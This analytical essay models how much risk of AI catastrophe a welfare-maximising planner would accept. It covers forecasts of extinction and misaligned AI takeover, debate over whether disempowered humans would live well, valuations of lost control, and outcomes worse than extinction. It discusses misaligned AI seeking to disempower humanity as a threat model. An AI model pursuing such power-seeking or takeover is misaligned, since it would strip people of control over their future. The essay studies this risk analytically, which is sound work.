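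The rapid scenario better matches a model with 10% growth, but its 10% probability of catastrophe isn't a probability of extinction. The question covers everything from the loss of a tenth of humanity to the loss of everyone. Jones's planner weighs deaths in proportion to their number, so if a tenth of people died at once and the rest enjoyed the benefits of AI, the future would be worth 90% of 341.7, or 307.5. The planner would accept up to a 49% risk of that outcome alone, ten times the extinction cutoff. The question also wouldn't count a peaceful and permanent loss of control as a catastrophe.

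An earlier tournament run by the institute asked about mass death and extinction separately, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the medians. Experts put the chance of AI killing at least 10% of people within five years at 12%, and of AI causing extinction at 3%. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave 2% and 0.4%. The extinction figure was a quarter of the larger figure for experts and a fifth for superforecasters. Applying those shares to the 10% from 2026 would give an extinction probability of 2–2.5%, below Jones's cutoff. This is only a rough guide, because the tournament took place in 2022 and a ratio between two medians may not match any individual forecaster's view.

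Forecasters have also estimated the probability of outcomes other than extinction. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. They defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Concerned experts gave a 20% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

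Jhrosenberg, one of the organisers, explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find criteria for deciding when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. To keep the question clear, they left out much of what Ord's definition covers. Their narrower definition would exclude a booming economy under AI control with billions of powerless people, however badly those people lived.

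In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how likely it is that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will result from an AI failure. The median answer from 368 forecasters was 35%. To get the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI failure, this figure has to be multiplied by the probability of a global catastrophe. If that were 15%, the result would be just over 5%.

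The word "catastrophic" can also mean something far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 0.012% of humanity. In Jones's model, that would be a loss of roughly 0.04 units of welfare, compared with a gain of 16.7 from successful AI.

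### Survival after an AI takeover

Many researchers estimate the chance of losing control without saying what would happen to people afterwards. In his 2022 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe through disempowerment at more than 10% by 2070. AI Impacts lists Buck Shlegeris's 25% for an "AI coup", Eli Lifland's 35% for a misaligned takeover this century, and Stuart Armstrong's range of 5–30% for AI threatening humanity's survival or permanently curtailing its potential. To use a takeover estimate, a modeller also needs the probability that everyone dies if AI takes over.

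In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a misaligned takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also thinks that, on typical worldviews, people's actions shouldn't depend much on whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%.

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk can depend heavily on how often takeover leads to extinction. If takeover is the only failure and survivors live in the poor future worth 250, the acceptable risk is 14.3% when extinction follows a tenth of takeovers and 5.3% when it follows nine-tenths. If the other takeovers immediately kill half the population, the gap narrows, and the acceptable risks become 7.3% and 5.1%. The number of deaths short of extinction can therefore affect the acceptable risk about as much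 as whether anyone survives.

Takeover and mass death also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be subtracted. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's guesses of 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI. The chance of a takeover that leaves most people alive could be higher than the 2-point difference, because some of the 20% could come from events without a takeover, such as a war during the transition.

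Freitas Groff (2023) draws historical evidence from cases where one species became much more capable than others, such as the disappearance of large animals after humans arrived and the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. His estimates for the share of species that die out range from zero to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%. The thirteenfold gap between these averages suggests that the analogies are weak evidence for any particular estimate. But he separately estimates the share of resources that the more capable species controls, and a model that includes disempowerment needs the same separation.

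None of these forecasts gives a separate probability for a future in which lives are worse than not existing. The closest is an older survey question, quoted by Critch and Krueger, that asked researchers to divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. The question gave human extinction as its example of that category, and a future of lasting misery would fall into it as well, so the 5% doesn't separate the two.

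A modeller who includes such a future therefore has to assume its probability and test several values. Even small probabilities can matter, because a 2.6% chance of the terrible future worth −300 is enough to cancel the whole gain from AI.

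## Valuing human disempowerment

An estimate of how likely humans are to lose control does not measure how well they would live afterwards. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leong (2024) shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung on the Effective Altruism Forum, and commenters soon discussed this question.

Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. People will be able to build AI capable of this, and commercial incentives and coordination failures will lead them to do so. Some of that AI will be misaligned, meaning its goals will differ from what its designers intended. Misaligned AI will then try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals. Dung counts extinction as one form of disempowerment.

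Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep humans in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett considers the first future acceptable and more or less what AI will bring by default. He thinks the second would be much worse but is less likely. He reads Dung's argument as showing only that one of the two will happen, and then implying that the result is bad.

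Dung agreed that he could have defined the term more clearly and said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He considers both of Barnett's futures significant, though ethically different. He thinks the ambiguity affects only one step of his argument, the claim that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. Someone who expects AIs to compromise with people should find the comfortable future much more likely than the oppressive one.

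Barnett does expect compromise, arguing that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade, even between parties with unequal power and unrelated goals. Wei Dai, another participant, answered that economists still disagree about what causes wars, and that two sides can misjudge their chances. If AIs put their chance of winning at 99% and humans put their own at 50%, each side will demand more than the other will grant.

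That disagreement is about how likely each future is. A welfare calculation also requires a separate value for each, since the two futures correspond closely to relative and absolute disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A modeller can represent them with a low fixed level of consumption, a share of a growing economy, or a yearly penalty for the loss of control itself. The worked values below apply Jones's calibration at γ = 2 to futures he doesn't consider, and each acceptable risk assumes that disempowerment is the only way AI can go wrong.

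### Low consumption that never recovers

The simplest method is to fix consumption at a fraction of today's level forever. Flow utility is 7 − 1/c, so people who consume half as much as today get 7 − 2, or 5 units a year. At a discount rate of 2%, that future is worth 250. This is the poor but tolerable future of the earlier mixtures, and its acceptable risk is 18.2%. At a quarter of today's consumption, flow utility is 3, the future is worth 150, and the acceptable risk is 8.7%. The first halving of consumption lowers the future's value by 50 units and the second by 100, because each lost dollar matters more to a poorer person. Flow utility turns negative below one-seventh of today's consumption.

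The same method quantifies Barnett's "high absolute standard of living". If consumption stays at twice today's level forever, flow utility is 6.5 and the future is worth 325, exactly as much as the future without AI. Ordinary growth would take people past that level after 35 years, but under AI they would have it from the start, and the planner gives the early years more weight. For an average American, twice the 2025 level is about $123,000 a year. A modeller who expects disempowered people to live at least that well has no reason, within this model, to count disempowerment as a failure.

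Assuming that human consumption stays fixed is reasonable if AI systems outbid people for land and energy as fast as the economy grows. The assumption is harder to justify if people keep their property or receive a steady share of output, since their consumption would then grow with the economy.

### A share of a growing economy

Suppose instead that human consumption falls to a fraction s of today's level when AI takes over and then grows at 10% a year. The ceiling is still worth 350, but the shortfall from living below it, 8.3 units in a successful transition, is now 1/s times as large:

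B = 350 − 8.3/s.

The shortfall without AI is 25 units, so this future is better than having no AI if s is above one-third. If s is below one-third, the acceptable risk is 2s/(1 − s), which is 67% when consumption first falls to a quarter of today's level and 22% when it falls to a tenth.

Those limits are generous for such severe initial losses. Someone who starts at a tenth of today's consumption gets back to today's level after 23 years of 10% growth, and the future is worth 267. If their consumption stayed at a tenth of today's level forever, the future would be worth −150. Whether disempowered people share in later growth therefore matters at least as much to a modeller as how far their consumption falls at first.

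The fraction s measures human consumption relative to its level today, not the human share of world income, which can become tiny while people get richer. Suppose output per person grows by 10% a year, but the share humans consume shrinks by 8% a year. Human consumption then grows by 2% a year, as it would without AI, and this future is also worth 325. After 58 years, humans consume less than 1% of output, but more than three times as much per person as today. Barnett's first future is therefore arithmetically possible.

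The result is also sensitive to how fast the human share shrinks, a rate few forecasters would claim to know to within three percentage points. If the share shrinks by 10% a year, consumption stays where it is now, the future is worth 300, and the acceptable risk falls from 100% to 40%. If it shrinks by 11%, consumption declines by 1% a year, the future is worth 250, and the acceptable risk is 18.2%.

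Total output is a poor guide to how disempowerment affects people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes an economy that appears to thrive by the usual measures while almost all activity goes into AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. A forecast of 10% GDP growth therefore can't replace a forecast of 10% growth in what people consume.

### A yearly penalty for lost control

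Both methods so far value only consumption, so they rank a prosperous population under AI rule level with an equally prosperous one that governs itself. A modeller who disagrees can leave consumption growing at 10% from today's level and subtract a penalty k from flow utility every year. One unit a year forever is worth 50 units today, so

B = 341.7 − 50k.

A penalty of 0.33, only about 6% of today's flow utility of 6, cancels the 16.7 units that AI adds. For a larger penalty k, the acceptable risk is 0.33/k, or 33% when k is 1 and 11% when k is 3.

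The extra consumption needed to offset a penalty of 0.33 depends on how rich people are. Someone at today's level would need 50% more consumption. Someone who already consumes twice as much would need to triple their consumption. At three times today's level, flow utility is 6.67, and no amount of extra consumption can offset the penalty because the ceiling is 7. If utility has a ceiling, any fixed penalty will outweigh all further growth once people are rich enough.

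The result therefore depends heavily on γ. For each of the three methods, the table gives the point at which disempowerment is exactly as good as going without AI.

| γ | Fixed consumption, as a multiple of today's | Initial consumption before 10% growth, as a share of today's | Yearly penalty on top of full AI growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 2.7 | 1.8% | 4.0 (67% of today's flow utility) |
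| 2 | 2.0 | 33% | 0.33 (6%) |
| 3 | 1.7 | 52% | 0.12 (2%) |

Under log utility, people keep gaining from growth for so long that they could lose two-thirds of today's flow utility every year and still do as well as without AI. At γ = 3, a loss of 2% is enough to cancel the gain from AI. Modellers who are cautious about extinction because they think extra consumption soon stops mattering should, for the same reason, be cautious about giving up control in exchange for growth.

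Longer lives weaken this conclusion. If AI also halves mortality, and disempowered people benefit too, the break-even penalty at γ = 2 rises from 0.33 to 2.0. People would then be trading control for twice the life expectancy as well as higher consumption.

The methods can be combined, as they must be for Barnett's second future, whose inhabitants are both poor and oppressed. With a quarter of today's consumption and a penalty of 1, flow utility is 2, the future is worth 100, and the acceptable risk is 6.9%. Suppose half of all disempowerment takes this form and the other half leaves people at twice today's consumption with no penalty. The average value is then 212.5 and the acceptable risk is 12.9%, compared with 6.9% if all disempowerment takes the first form and no limit if it all takes the second.

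### Why lost control might deserve a penalty

Some people value control only as protection. For them, control has no value once good treatment is guaranteed, and losing it is dangerous because nothing would guarantee good treatment. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that societies run by humans have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But those societies still depended on people, so people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

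A modeller who holds this view should set k to zero and include the danger in the forecast of people's welfare. Suppose disempowered people enjoy full AI growth, but each year there is a probability h that the AI systems in control permanently reduce them to half of today's consumption, a future worth 250 from that point on. Their prospects at the start are worth

7/(0.02 + h) − 1/(0.12 + h) + 250h/(0.02 + h).

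The first two terms are the value of the good years, which the planner now discounts more heavily because they may end. The third is the value of what follows if they do. At h = 0.4%, or roughly an 18% chance over 50 years, the total is 325 and AI no longer has any net benefit. If the AI systems would kill everyone instead, a yearly risk of 0.1% is enough to cancel the benefit. So someone who doesn't value self-government for its own sake can still think that comfortable disempowerment is no better than going without AI.

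These small risks don't by themselves show that human control is safer. Human governments can also impoverish or kill people, and Jones's no-AI path omits that danger. A fair comparison would add the corresponding risks to W0. This would make AI rule look better if it proved more stable than human rule.

Others hold that control matters in itself. Economists use the term procedural utility for the welfare people get from how decisions are made, rather than from their results. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends as an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life never fell below today's level. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots look after people so thoroughly that they leave them nothing to do. An essay in Nautilus similarly counts this disempowerment as an attempt at utopia gone terribly wrong.

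The story supports a penalty less strongly than it first appears to, because its characters lose control of both their society's direction and their own daily lives. People might lose only the first, and still choose their work, homes and partners while AI systems set the overall direction. It is unclear how much of the story's horror would remain in that case.

Another objection to the intrinsic view is that almost nobody today has a noticeable influence on humanity's long-run course, so it is unclear what an ordinary person would lose by being disempowered. A defender can reply that the value lies in belonging to a society that is accountable to its members, however small each member's part. That reply is plausible, but it implies that people whose governments are already accountable to nobody have less to lose, so the penalty would have to differ between people.

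### How much people value control

Control often brings better results, so to measure its intrinsic value, an experimenter has to test whether people will give up something to keep a decision when handing it over would serve them just as well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for this and found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights beyond any benefit from using them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *Data for "The intrinsic value of decision rights"*, repeated the experiment and closely reproduced the result for individuals.

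So people do seem to value making decisions for its own sake, at least when the decisions are personal and made in a laboratory. But the size of that value can't be converted into a penalty on lifetime welfare, because the money someone gives up to keep one decision doesn't show how much they would mind losing a thousand. They may miss the thousandth less than the first, or far more.

Evidence on how people value elections bears more directly on how they value collective control. People overwhelmingly endorse democracy when pollsters ask about it, but they don't have to give anything up to do so. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports that when the 2017–22 World Values Survey asked people to choose between freedom and security, a plurality chose freedom in only five of more than sixty countries. Comparisons of life satisfaction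 across countries are also hard to interpret, because people in richer countries report more of it on average and many rich countries are also free.

Adserà and colleagues estimated how much people value elections by asking them to choose between imaginary societies. They surveyed people online in eight countries, with around 2,000 respondents in each except Argentina and Singapore, which had fewer. Each person saw eight pairs of societies that differed at random in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, safety, public healthcare, what it takes to get ahead, and whether people chose the government in free elections. Because income varied independently of the other attributes, the researchers could calculate how much extra income would make up for having no elections.

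The average respondent in urban China would give up elections for extra income equal to a quarter of the national average, and the average American would need twice the national average. These figures come from the abstract; the introduction gives about a third and three times. Free elections raised the chance that a respondent chose a society by 8.9 percentage points in China, about 25 in the United States and 48.9 in Argentina. The country a person lived in accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much individuals valued elections, compared with around a quarter for income and safety.

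These prices fall on both sides of the break-even penalty of 0.33, which corresponds to a 50% rise in consumption for someone at today's level. If income is a fair stand-in for consumption, the Chinese price of 25% implies a penalty of 0.2, and the American price of 200% implies 0.67. At a penalty of 0.2, prosperous disempowerment is worth 331.7, slightly more than the future without AI, so the planner would accept any risk of it. At 0.67, it is worth 308.3 and the acceptable risk is 50%. The disagreement between Barnett and Dung about whether prosperous disempowerment is a bad outcome could therefore reflect a difference in values that also exists between countries.

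The survey also supports the form of the penalty. The effect of elections on people's choices stayed about the same at every income, while extra income mattered less to people who already had more. So the monetary value people placed on elections rose with income. A constant yearly penalty in Jones's model implies the same, and the value of a year of life in that model also rises, from 6 times yearly consumption today to 20 times when consumption triples. But incomes in the survey only went up to about 2.8 times the national average. Growth of 10% a year would take people past that in a little over ten years, so the survey can't show whether very rich people would still miss elections as much.

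An earlier study used a narrower range of incomes, which makes its estimates harder to convert. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would need their income to roughly triple before they gave up free elections. For Americans, the estimate was extra income equal to 219% of the national average. Respondents saw only personal incomes between 0.8 and 1.25 times the average, so this figure is a linear extrapolation far beyond the data.

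If the 219% increase is taken literally, the penalty is 0.69 and the acceptable risk is 49%. But the study may have measured how people trade elections against small changes in income near today's level, where one unit of consumption is worth one unit of utility. In that case, the penalty is about 2.2 and the acceptable risk is 15%. No rise in income from today's level could make up for a penalty that large, since reaching the ceiling on utility adds only one unit. The same survey answers can therefore imply penalties that differ by a factor of three, depending on how utility curves outside the range of incomes that people saw.

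Even with the higher penalty, prosperous disempowerment is worth 232, far better than extinction. The penalty would have to be 6.8 to make the two equally bad, which is more than the whole value of a year of life today. Anyone who treats prosperous disempowerment as equivalent to extinction needs a reason from outside these studies.

That reason might concern something larger than one country's elections. Respondents imagined a single society without elections, probably under human rulers, in a world where other societies have elections and regimes eventually fall. Permanent disempowerment would leave people nowhere to emigrate to and no later government to hope for. Respondents knew each society's income, safety and healthcare, so their answers don't simply reflect a fear of losing those. But they may have assumed that rulers who face no elections also censor and imprison people. If so,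 part of the price they put on elections is for protection from such mistreatment, and a modeller who has already allowed for mistreatment would count that part twice.

Valuations of control are also hard to extend from individuals to groups. Buffat and colleagues found that individuals and teams did not differ on average in the intrinsic value they placed on control, but teams that decided smoothly often placed almost no intrinsic value on it, while teams with conflicts valued it very highly. These experiments don't show which kind of team humanity resembles. Jones's model avoids the issue because its planner adds up individual welfare. Someone who believes that humanity's self-government has value beyond what it is worth to each person would need to add a term to the model, and surveys of individuals can't measure that term.

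Surveys can't reach the later generations who would live with disempowerment the longest. If those generations adapted and the penalty vanished after 50 years, the break-even penalty would rise from 0.33 to 0.53. Low valuations in countries without free elections could reflect such adaptation, but they could equally reflect older cultural differences. Even if adaptation were certain, a modeller would still have to decide whether people who no longer miss self-government are worse off without noticing it.

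## Valuing outcomes worse than extinction

People who survive a failed transition to AI might live so badly that extinction would have been better. To value such a future, a modeller needs a zero point, the level of welfare at which being alive is exactly as good as being dead. Each year lived above the zero point adds to a future's value, and each year lived below it subtracts.

Jones's model implies that some lives have negative value, which is a serious claim to make about other people. This implication is a side effect of a calibration meant for another purpose.

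### Where the utility curve reaches zero

At γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. It reaches zero at one-seventh of that average, or about $5,700 using Jones's figure of $40,000. At γ = 3, the zero point is about 28% of the average, or $11,100. Under log utility, it is about 0.25%, or $100.

These levels differ so much because the calibration fixes the curve only at today's American consumption, and γ determines the rest of it, including how quickly life gets worse as people become poorer.

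Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations, where conditions are not much better than they have been for most people throughout history. At a fiftieth of American consumption and γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 50, or −43. Taken literally, this implies that most human lives have been far worse than death. But many people live on less than $5,700 a year and plainly want to go on living, so the utility curve must be wrong at that level.

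Moving the zero point doesn't fix this, because no curve with γ = 2 can fit both what Americans pay for safety and the wish of very poor people to stay alive. At γ = 2, the ceiling would have to be 50 for life at a fiftieth of American consumption to be just worth living. A year of an average American's life would then be worth 49 years of consumption, or almost $2 million, which is about eight times the estimate based on what people pay for safety.

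The curve starts to fail even above its zero point. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which is less than one year when c is below two-sevenths. The curve implies that someone that poor would refuse to give up a year's consumption to live through the year, although they can't consume anything if they are dead. Jones mentions this problem in a note and credits it to the economist Sherwin Rosen. The curve is therefore unreliable at a quarter of today's consumption, where it values a future at 150, and more so at a tenth, where it gives −150.

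### A ceiling without a floor

When γ is above 1, flow utility has an upper bound of ū but no lower bound. Suppose AI leaves a disempowered population at 1% of today's American consumption forever. At γ = 2, each person's utility is 7 − 100 = −93 a year, and the future is worth −4,650. If that is the only way AI can fail, the acceptable risk is 16.7/4,991.7, or 0.33%, compared with 4.9% when failure means extinction.

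| γ | Zero point, as a share of today's consumption | Flow utility at 2% of today's consumption | Flow utility at 1% | Acceptable risk if failure leaves people at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 0.25% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | −43 | −93 | 0.33% |
| 3 | 28% | −1,244 | −4,994 | 0.002% |

People consuming 1% as much as Americans would each live on $400 a year, half as much as people in the least developed nations. That would be a terrible future, but the evidence on American safety spending does not show that such a life would be 15 times as bad as an American's life is good, or that halving very poor people's income would more than double their misery.

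Uncertainty about how poor people would be makes the problem worse. Suppose a modeller treats every level of consumption for survivors between zero and today's level as equally likely. At γ = 2, the average of 1/c over that range is infinite, so B is minus infinity and no risk is acceptable. If the modeller excludes consumption below 1% of today's level, the acceptable risk becomes 7.4%. If the lower limit is a millionth of today's level, it is 2.4%. At γ = 3, the same two limits give 0.24% and about one in four million. The acceptable risk can therefore depend almost entirely on a limit that the modeller chose to keep the arithmetic finite.

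### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued about this problem since Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. The answer depends on how poor they might be then, because a unit is worth far more to someone who has almost nothing. At γ = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone consuming 1% of today's level as it is to someone today.

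If growth followed a bell curve of known width, disasters would be rare enough to keep the average finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and the true width could be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this gives the distribution fat tails, so the probability of an extreme loss shrinks slowly as the loss gets larger. The value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks, which makes the average infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

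To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people starve to death. At γ = 2, his utility function is 1/D − 1/c above that level and zero below it. This is Jones's curve with 1/D in place of 7. Weitzman assumes a life is worth about 100 times consumption per person, which gives a D of about 1% of current consumption. If the relevant value is instead that of civilisation as a whole, and it is ten times higher per person, D falls to 0.1%.

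In Jones's calibration, the same rule would count anyone below one-seventh of today's consumption as dead. A future at 1% of today's consumption would then be worth zero instead of −4,650, and the acceptable risk would return to 4.9%. The rule is sensible if people that poor would starve. But it also rules out every outcome worse than death, so it can't help a modeller worried about people being kept alive in misery.

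*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) reviews criticisms of the theorem. Some critics say that if the first unit sent to the future has infinite value, it follows only that people should send something, and the best amount is still finite. Millner replies that this assumes a guaranteed way to send it. If disaster remains possible under every policy, the problem can reappear when choosing between policies. Other critics argue that physics limits how much the planet can warm by any given date, which would remove the fat tail in temperature. But consumption could reach zero at some finite temperature, and when the risk-aversion coefficient is 1 or more, any chance of that makes expected welfare minus infinity.

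Millner finds the criticism of the utility function more convincing. Nordhaus likewise attributes the theorem's result to fat tails combined with strong risk aversion. Economists chose the standard function largely for convenience, and nobody fitted it to people's views about near-total ruin. Millner recommends a function that stays finite when consumption is zero.

A simple version for Jones's model at γ = 2 adds a small constant ν to consumption before taking the reciprocal. Once the curve is refitted to the same value of life today, flow utility has a floor of 5 − 1/ν at zero consumption, which is −5 if ν is 0.1 and −95 if ν is 0.01. We can't tell which value is right from how much Americans spend on safety, so choosing ν amounts to choosing how bad destitution is.

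Weitzman anticipated this remedy and objected that a bound only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the bound. One of Millner's examples partly supports this objection, since changing the corresponding constant from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a future unit by a factor of about 100 million, although further increases make little difference. Millner also shows that a floor for each person does not guarantee one for society. Combining the preferences of people with different attitudes to risk can still produce a total with no lower limit, because the most risk-averse can dominate even if they are a vanishingly small share of the population.

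In later work, Weitzman describes the theorem's main value as a warning that analysts should take extreme losses seriously. That seems the right lesson for models of AI too, because the theorem gives a good reason to include terrible outcomes but a poor basis for deciding how bad they are.

### Asking people about states worse than dead

Health economists estimate directly how bad a life can be. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of the possible combinations of answers on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, then use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

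The usual method for valuing health states is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. Someone who answers seven gives the state a value of 0.7. This doesn't work for states worse than dead, because nobody can live a negative number of years. *Time trade-off* describes an older British procedure that compares immediate death with a mixture of time in full health and time in the bad state. If someone needs nine years in full health to make up for one year in the state, its value is −9. *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* points out that values from this kind of procedure can be extremely negative and may not be on the same scale as the positive ones.

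The newer method adds ten years in full health before the ten years in the bad state. The interviewer then asks how many years in full health alone would be as good as the whole sequence. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* calculates the state's value by subtracting ten from that number and dividing the result by ten. A person who answers four would give up six good years to avoid ten bad ones, so the state's value is −0.6. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, using the added years for every state made answers depend too much on how interviewers framed the question, so researchers now use them only for states worse than dead.

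*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used this method in interviews with 1,200 adults, who valued 102 health states between them. The lowest score is −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the older UK set from the 1990s. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

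Multiplying a score by 6, today's flow utility, converts it to Jones's scale. The table assumes that AI can fail only by leaving everyone in the worst state forever.

| Source of the lowest score | Score | B | Acceptable risk p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier value set for England | −0.285 | −86 | 3.9% |
| Current UK value set | −0.567 | −170 | 3.3% |
| Older UK value set | −0.594 | −178 | 3.2% |
| Lowest answer the newer method can record | −1 | −300 | 2.6% |

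In the last row, life is as bad as today's average life is good. Even there, the acceptable risk is about eight times the 0.33% that the consumption curve gives for extreme poverty. These values are also much less sensitive to the modeller's choices, since making the worst state more than three times as bad lowers the acceptable risk by only a third.

Multiplying by 6 treats the average life today as full health, but *EQ-5D population norms for England* reports a mean score of 0.891 for English adults under the new UK value set, where full health is 1. If a flow utility of 6 corresponds to that score, full health is worth 6.7, and the acceptable risk for the worst state falls from 3.3% to 3.1%.

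How researchers handle extreme answers matters more. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, the source of the earlier English set, places only 5.1% of health states below zero, compared with over a third in the older UK set. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* explains two difficulties with such data. Some respondents never give a value below zero, perhaps because they don't believe any state could be worse than death. Others would rather die at once than live through the ten good years and then the ten bad ones. The method records their answer as −1, but the true value could be far lower.

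The scores also describe illness, usually as imagined by people who don't have it. People who live with a severe condition may find it less terrible than others expect. But respondents imagining illness probably don't consider captivity or deliberate cruelty, and ten years of either is not the same as a lifetime. The current UK score is therefore a defensible starting value for a negative-welfare outcome, but such an outcome could be worse.

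### How much weight suffering should have

Some researchers worry about futures much worse than any health state. They use the term s-risk for a risk of suffering on a vast scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) applies the term to risks of suffering that would greatly exceed all suffering on Earth so far, and argues that such risks deserve far more attention.

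The literature describes several ways AI could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. AI systems might create minds that suffer as a by-product of some other task. Hostile systems might threaten each other with causing suffering, then carry out the threats. A cruel ruler might use AI to keep people alive and torment them. Critics reply that these scenarios need unusual motives or circumstances, because an AI indifferent to people would have little reason to keep them alive. Defenders point to factory farming, in which people cause enormous suffering without wanting to, because preventing it costs money. But farmers keep animals because they are useful, and it is less clear why an advanced AI would need beings that suffer.

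People who agree on how likely such a future is and what living in it would be like can still disagree about how much it should count. If a year of life in that future is as bad as a year of life today is good, then on a symmetric view it cancels one year of today's life, and on a suffering-weighted view it cancels several. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond some threshold.

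The table applies these views to a terrible future worth −300 before any weighting. The last column adds a 1% chance that the same future happens without AI, which lowers W0.

| View | Value of the terrible future | Acceptable risk if there is no such risk without AI | Acceptable risk if there is a 1% risk without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −300 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Suffering counts 10 times | −3,000 | 0.50% | 1.5% |
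| Suffering counts 100 times | −30,000 | 0.055% | 1.1% |
| Lexical | No finite value | 0% | 1.0% |

If doing without AI carries no risk of extreme suffering, the lexical planner rejects AI that carries any, whatever its benefits. If both options carry some risk, the planner chooses the one with less, and growth matters only to break a tie. As the weight on suffering increases, the acceptable risk approaches the same 1%. A strongly suffering-focused planner therefore needs to know how likely terrible futures, such as a lasting human tyranny, are without AI. The baseline of 325 leaves these futures out.

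In the second and third rows, the weight and the intensity of the suffering are interchangeable. A planner who weighs suffering symmetrically but expects it to be ten times as intense reaches the same 0.50% as one who multiplies by ten for ethical reasons. A modeller who uses time trade-off scores should also be careful about adding a weight, because the scores already reflect how many good years respondents would sacrifice to avoid bad ones. Extra weight needs a further reason, such as the possibility that the people in the terrible future are not the people who enjoy AI's benefits. Many people think it is harder to justify one person's suffering by someone else's gain than by their own.

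Suffering-focused views can favour extinction. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism, the view that people should only minimise suffering, by imagining a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. The view seems to require the ruler to do it. The lexical planner in the table faces the same problem, since extinction reduces the risk of extreme suffering from 1% to zero. A planner who instead gives suffering a weight above about 107 would also prefer immediate extinction, because even the future without AI would then be worth less than zero.

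A defender of these views can say that killing everyone would be wrong whatever it prevented, or that any real attempt would probably cause terrible suffering. The first reply is reasonable, but it adds a moral rule that isn't part of a welfare calculation. The second doesn't apply to Smart's case, in which the destruction is painless by assumption.

The lexical view also needs a threshold of suffering above which growth could never justify even the smallest risk. Growth could still justify a risk of suffering just below that threshold, even if the people involved could barely tell the difference. One possible threshold is the point at which the sufferers themselves would accept no compensation. Some respondents who give a health state the lowest possible score may be unwilling to accept it for any compensation, but the method can't distinguish them from people who would have accepted it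 in exchange for 30 good years.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous suffering

If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, a bad enough future can determine the decision however unlikely it is. A future a million times worse than −300 would cancel the gain from AI at a probability of about one in 18 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability, and if someone did, a critic could respond by proposing a still worse future. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who gets a philosopher's wallet by promising an ever larger reward, until even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

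In Jones's model, the objection applies to suffering but not to happiness. The ceiling means no future can be worth more than 350 at the baseline discount rate, so tiny chances of a wonderful future can't offset tiny chances of a terrible one. This asymmetry may be right, but it comes from a utility function that economists adopted for other reasons.

The objection isn't a reason to exclude negative-welfare outcomes in general. With the health scores, the cutoffs are between 2.6% and 3.9%, and even a future ten times worse than −300 gives a cutoff of one in 200. People routinely insure against less likely events. For the cutoff to fall to one in a million, the terrible future would have to be more than 55,000 times as bad as today's lives are good. A factor that large is more likely to come from the number of sufferers than from how much each one suffers.

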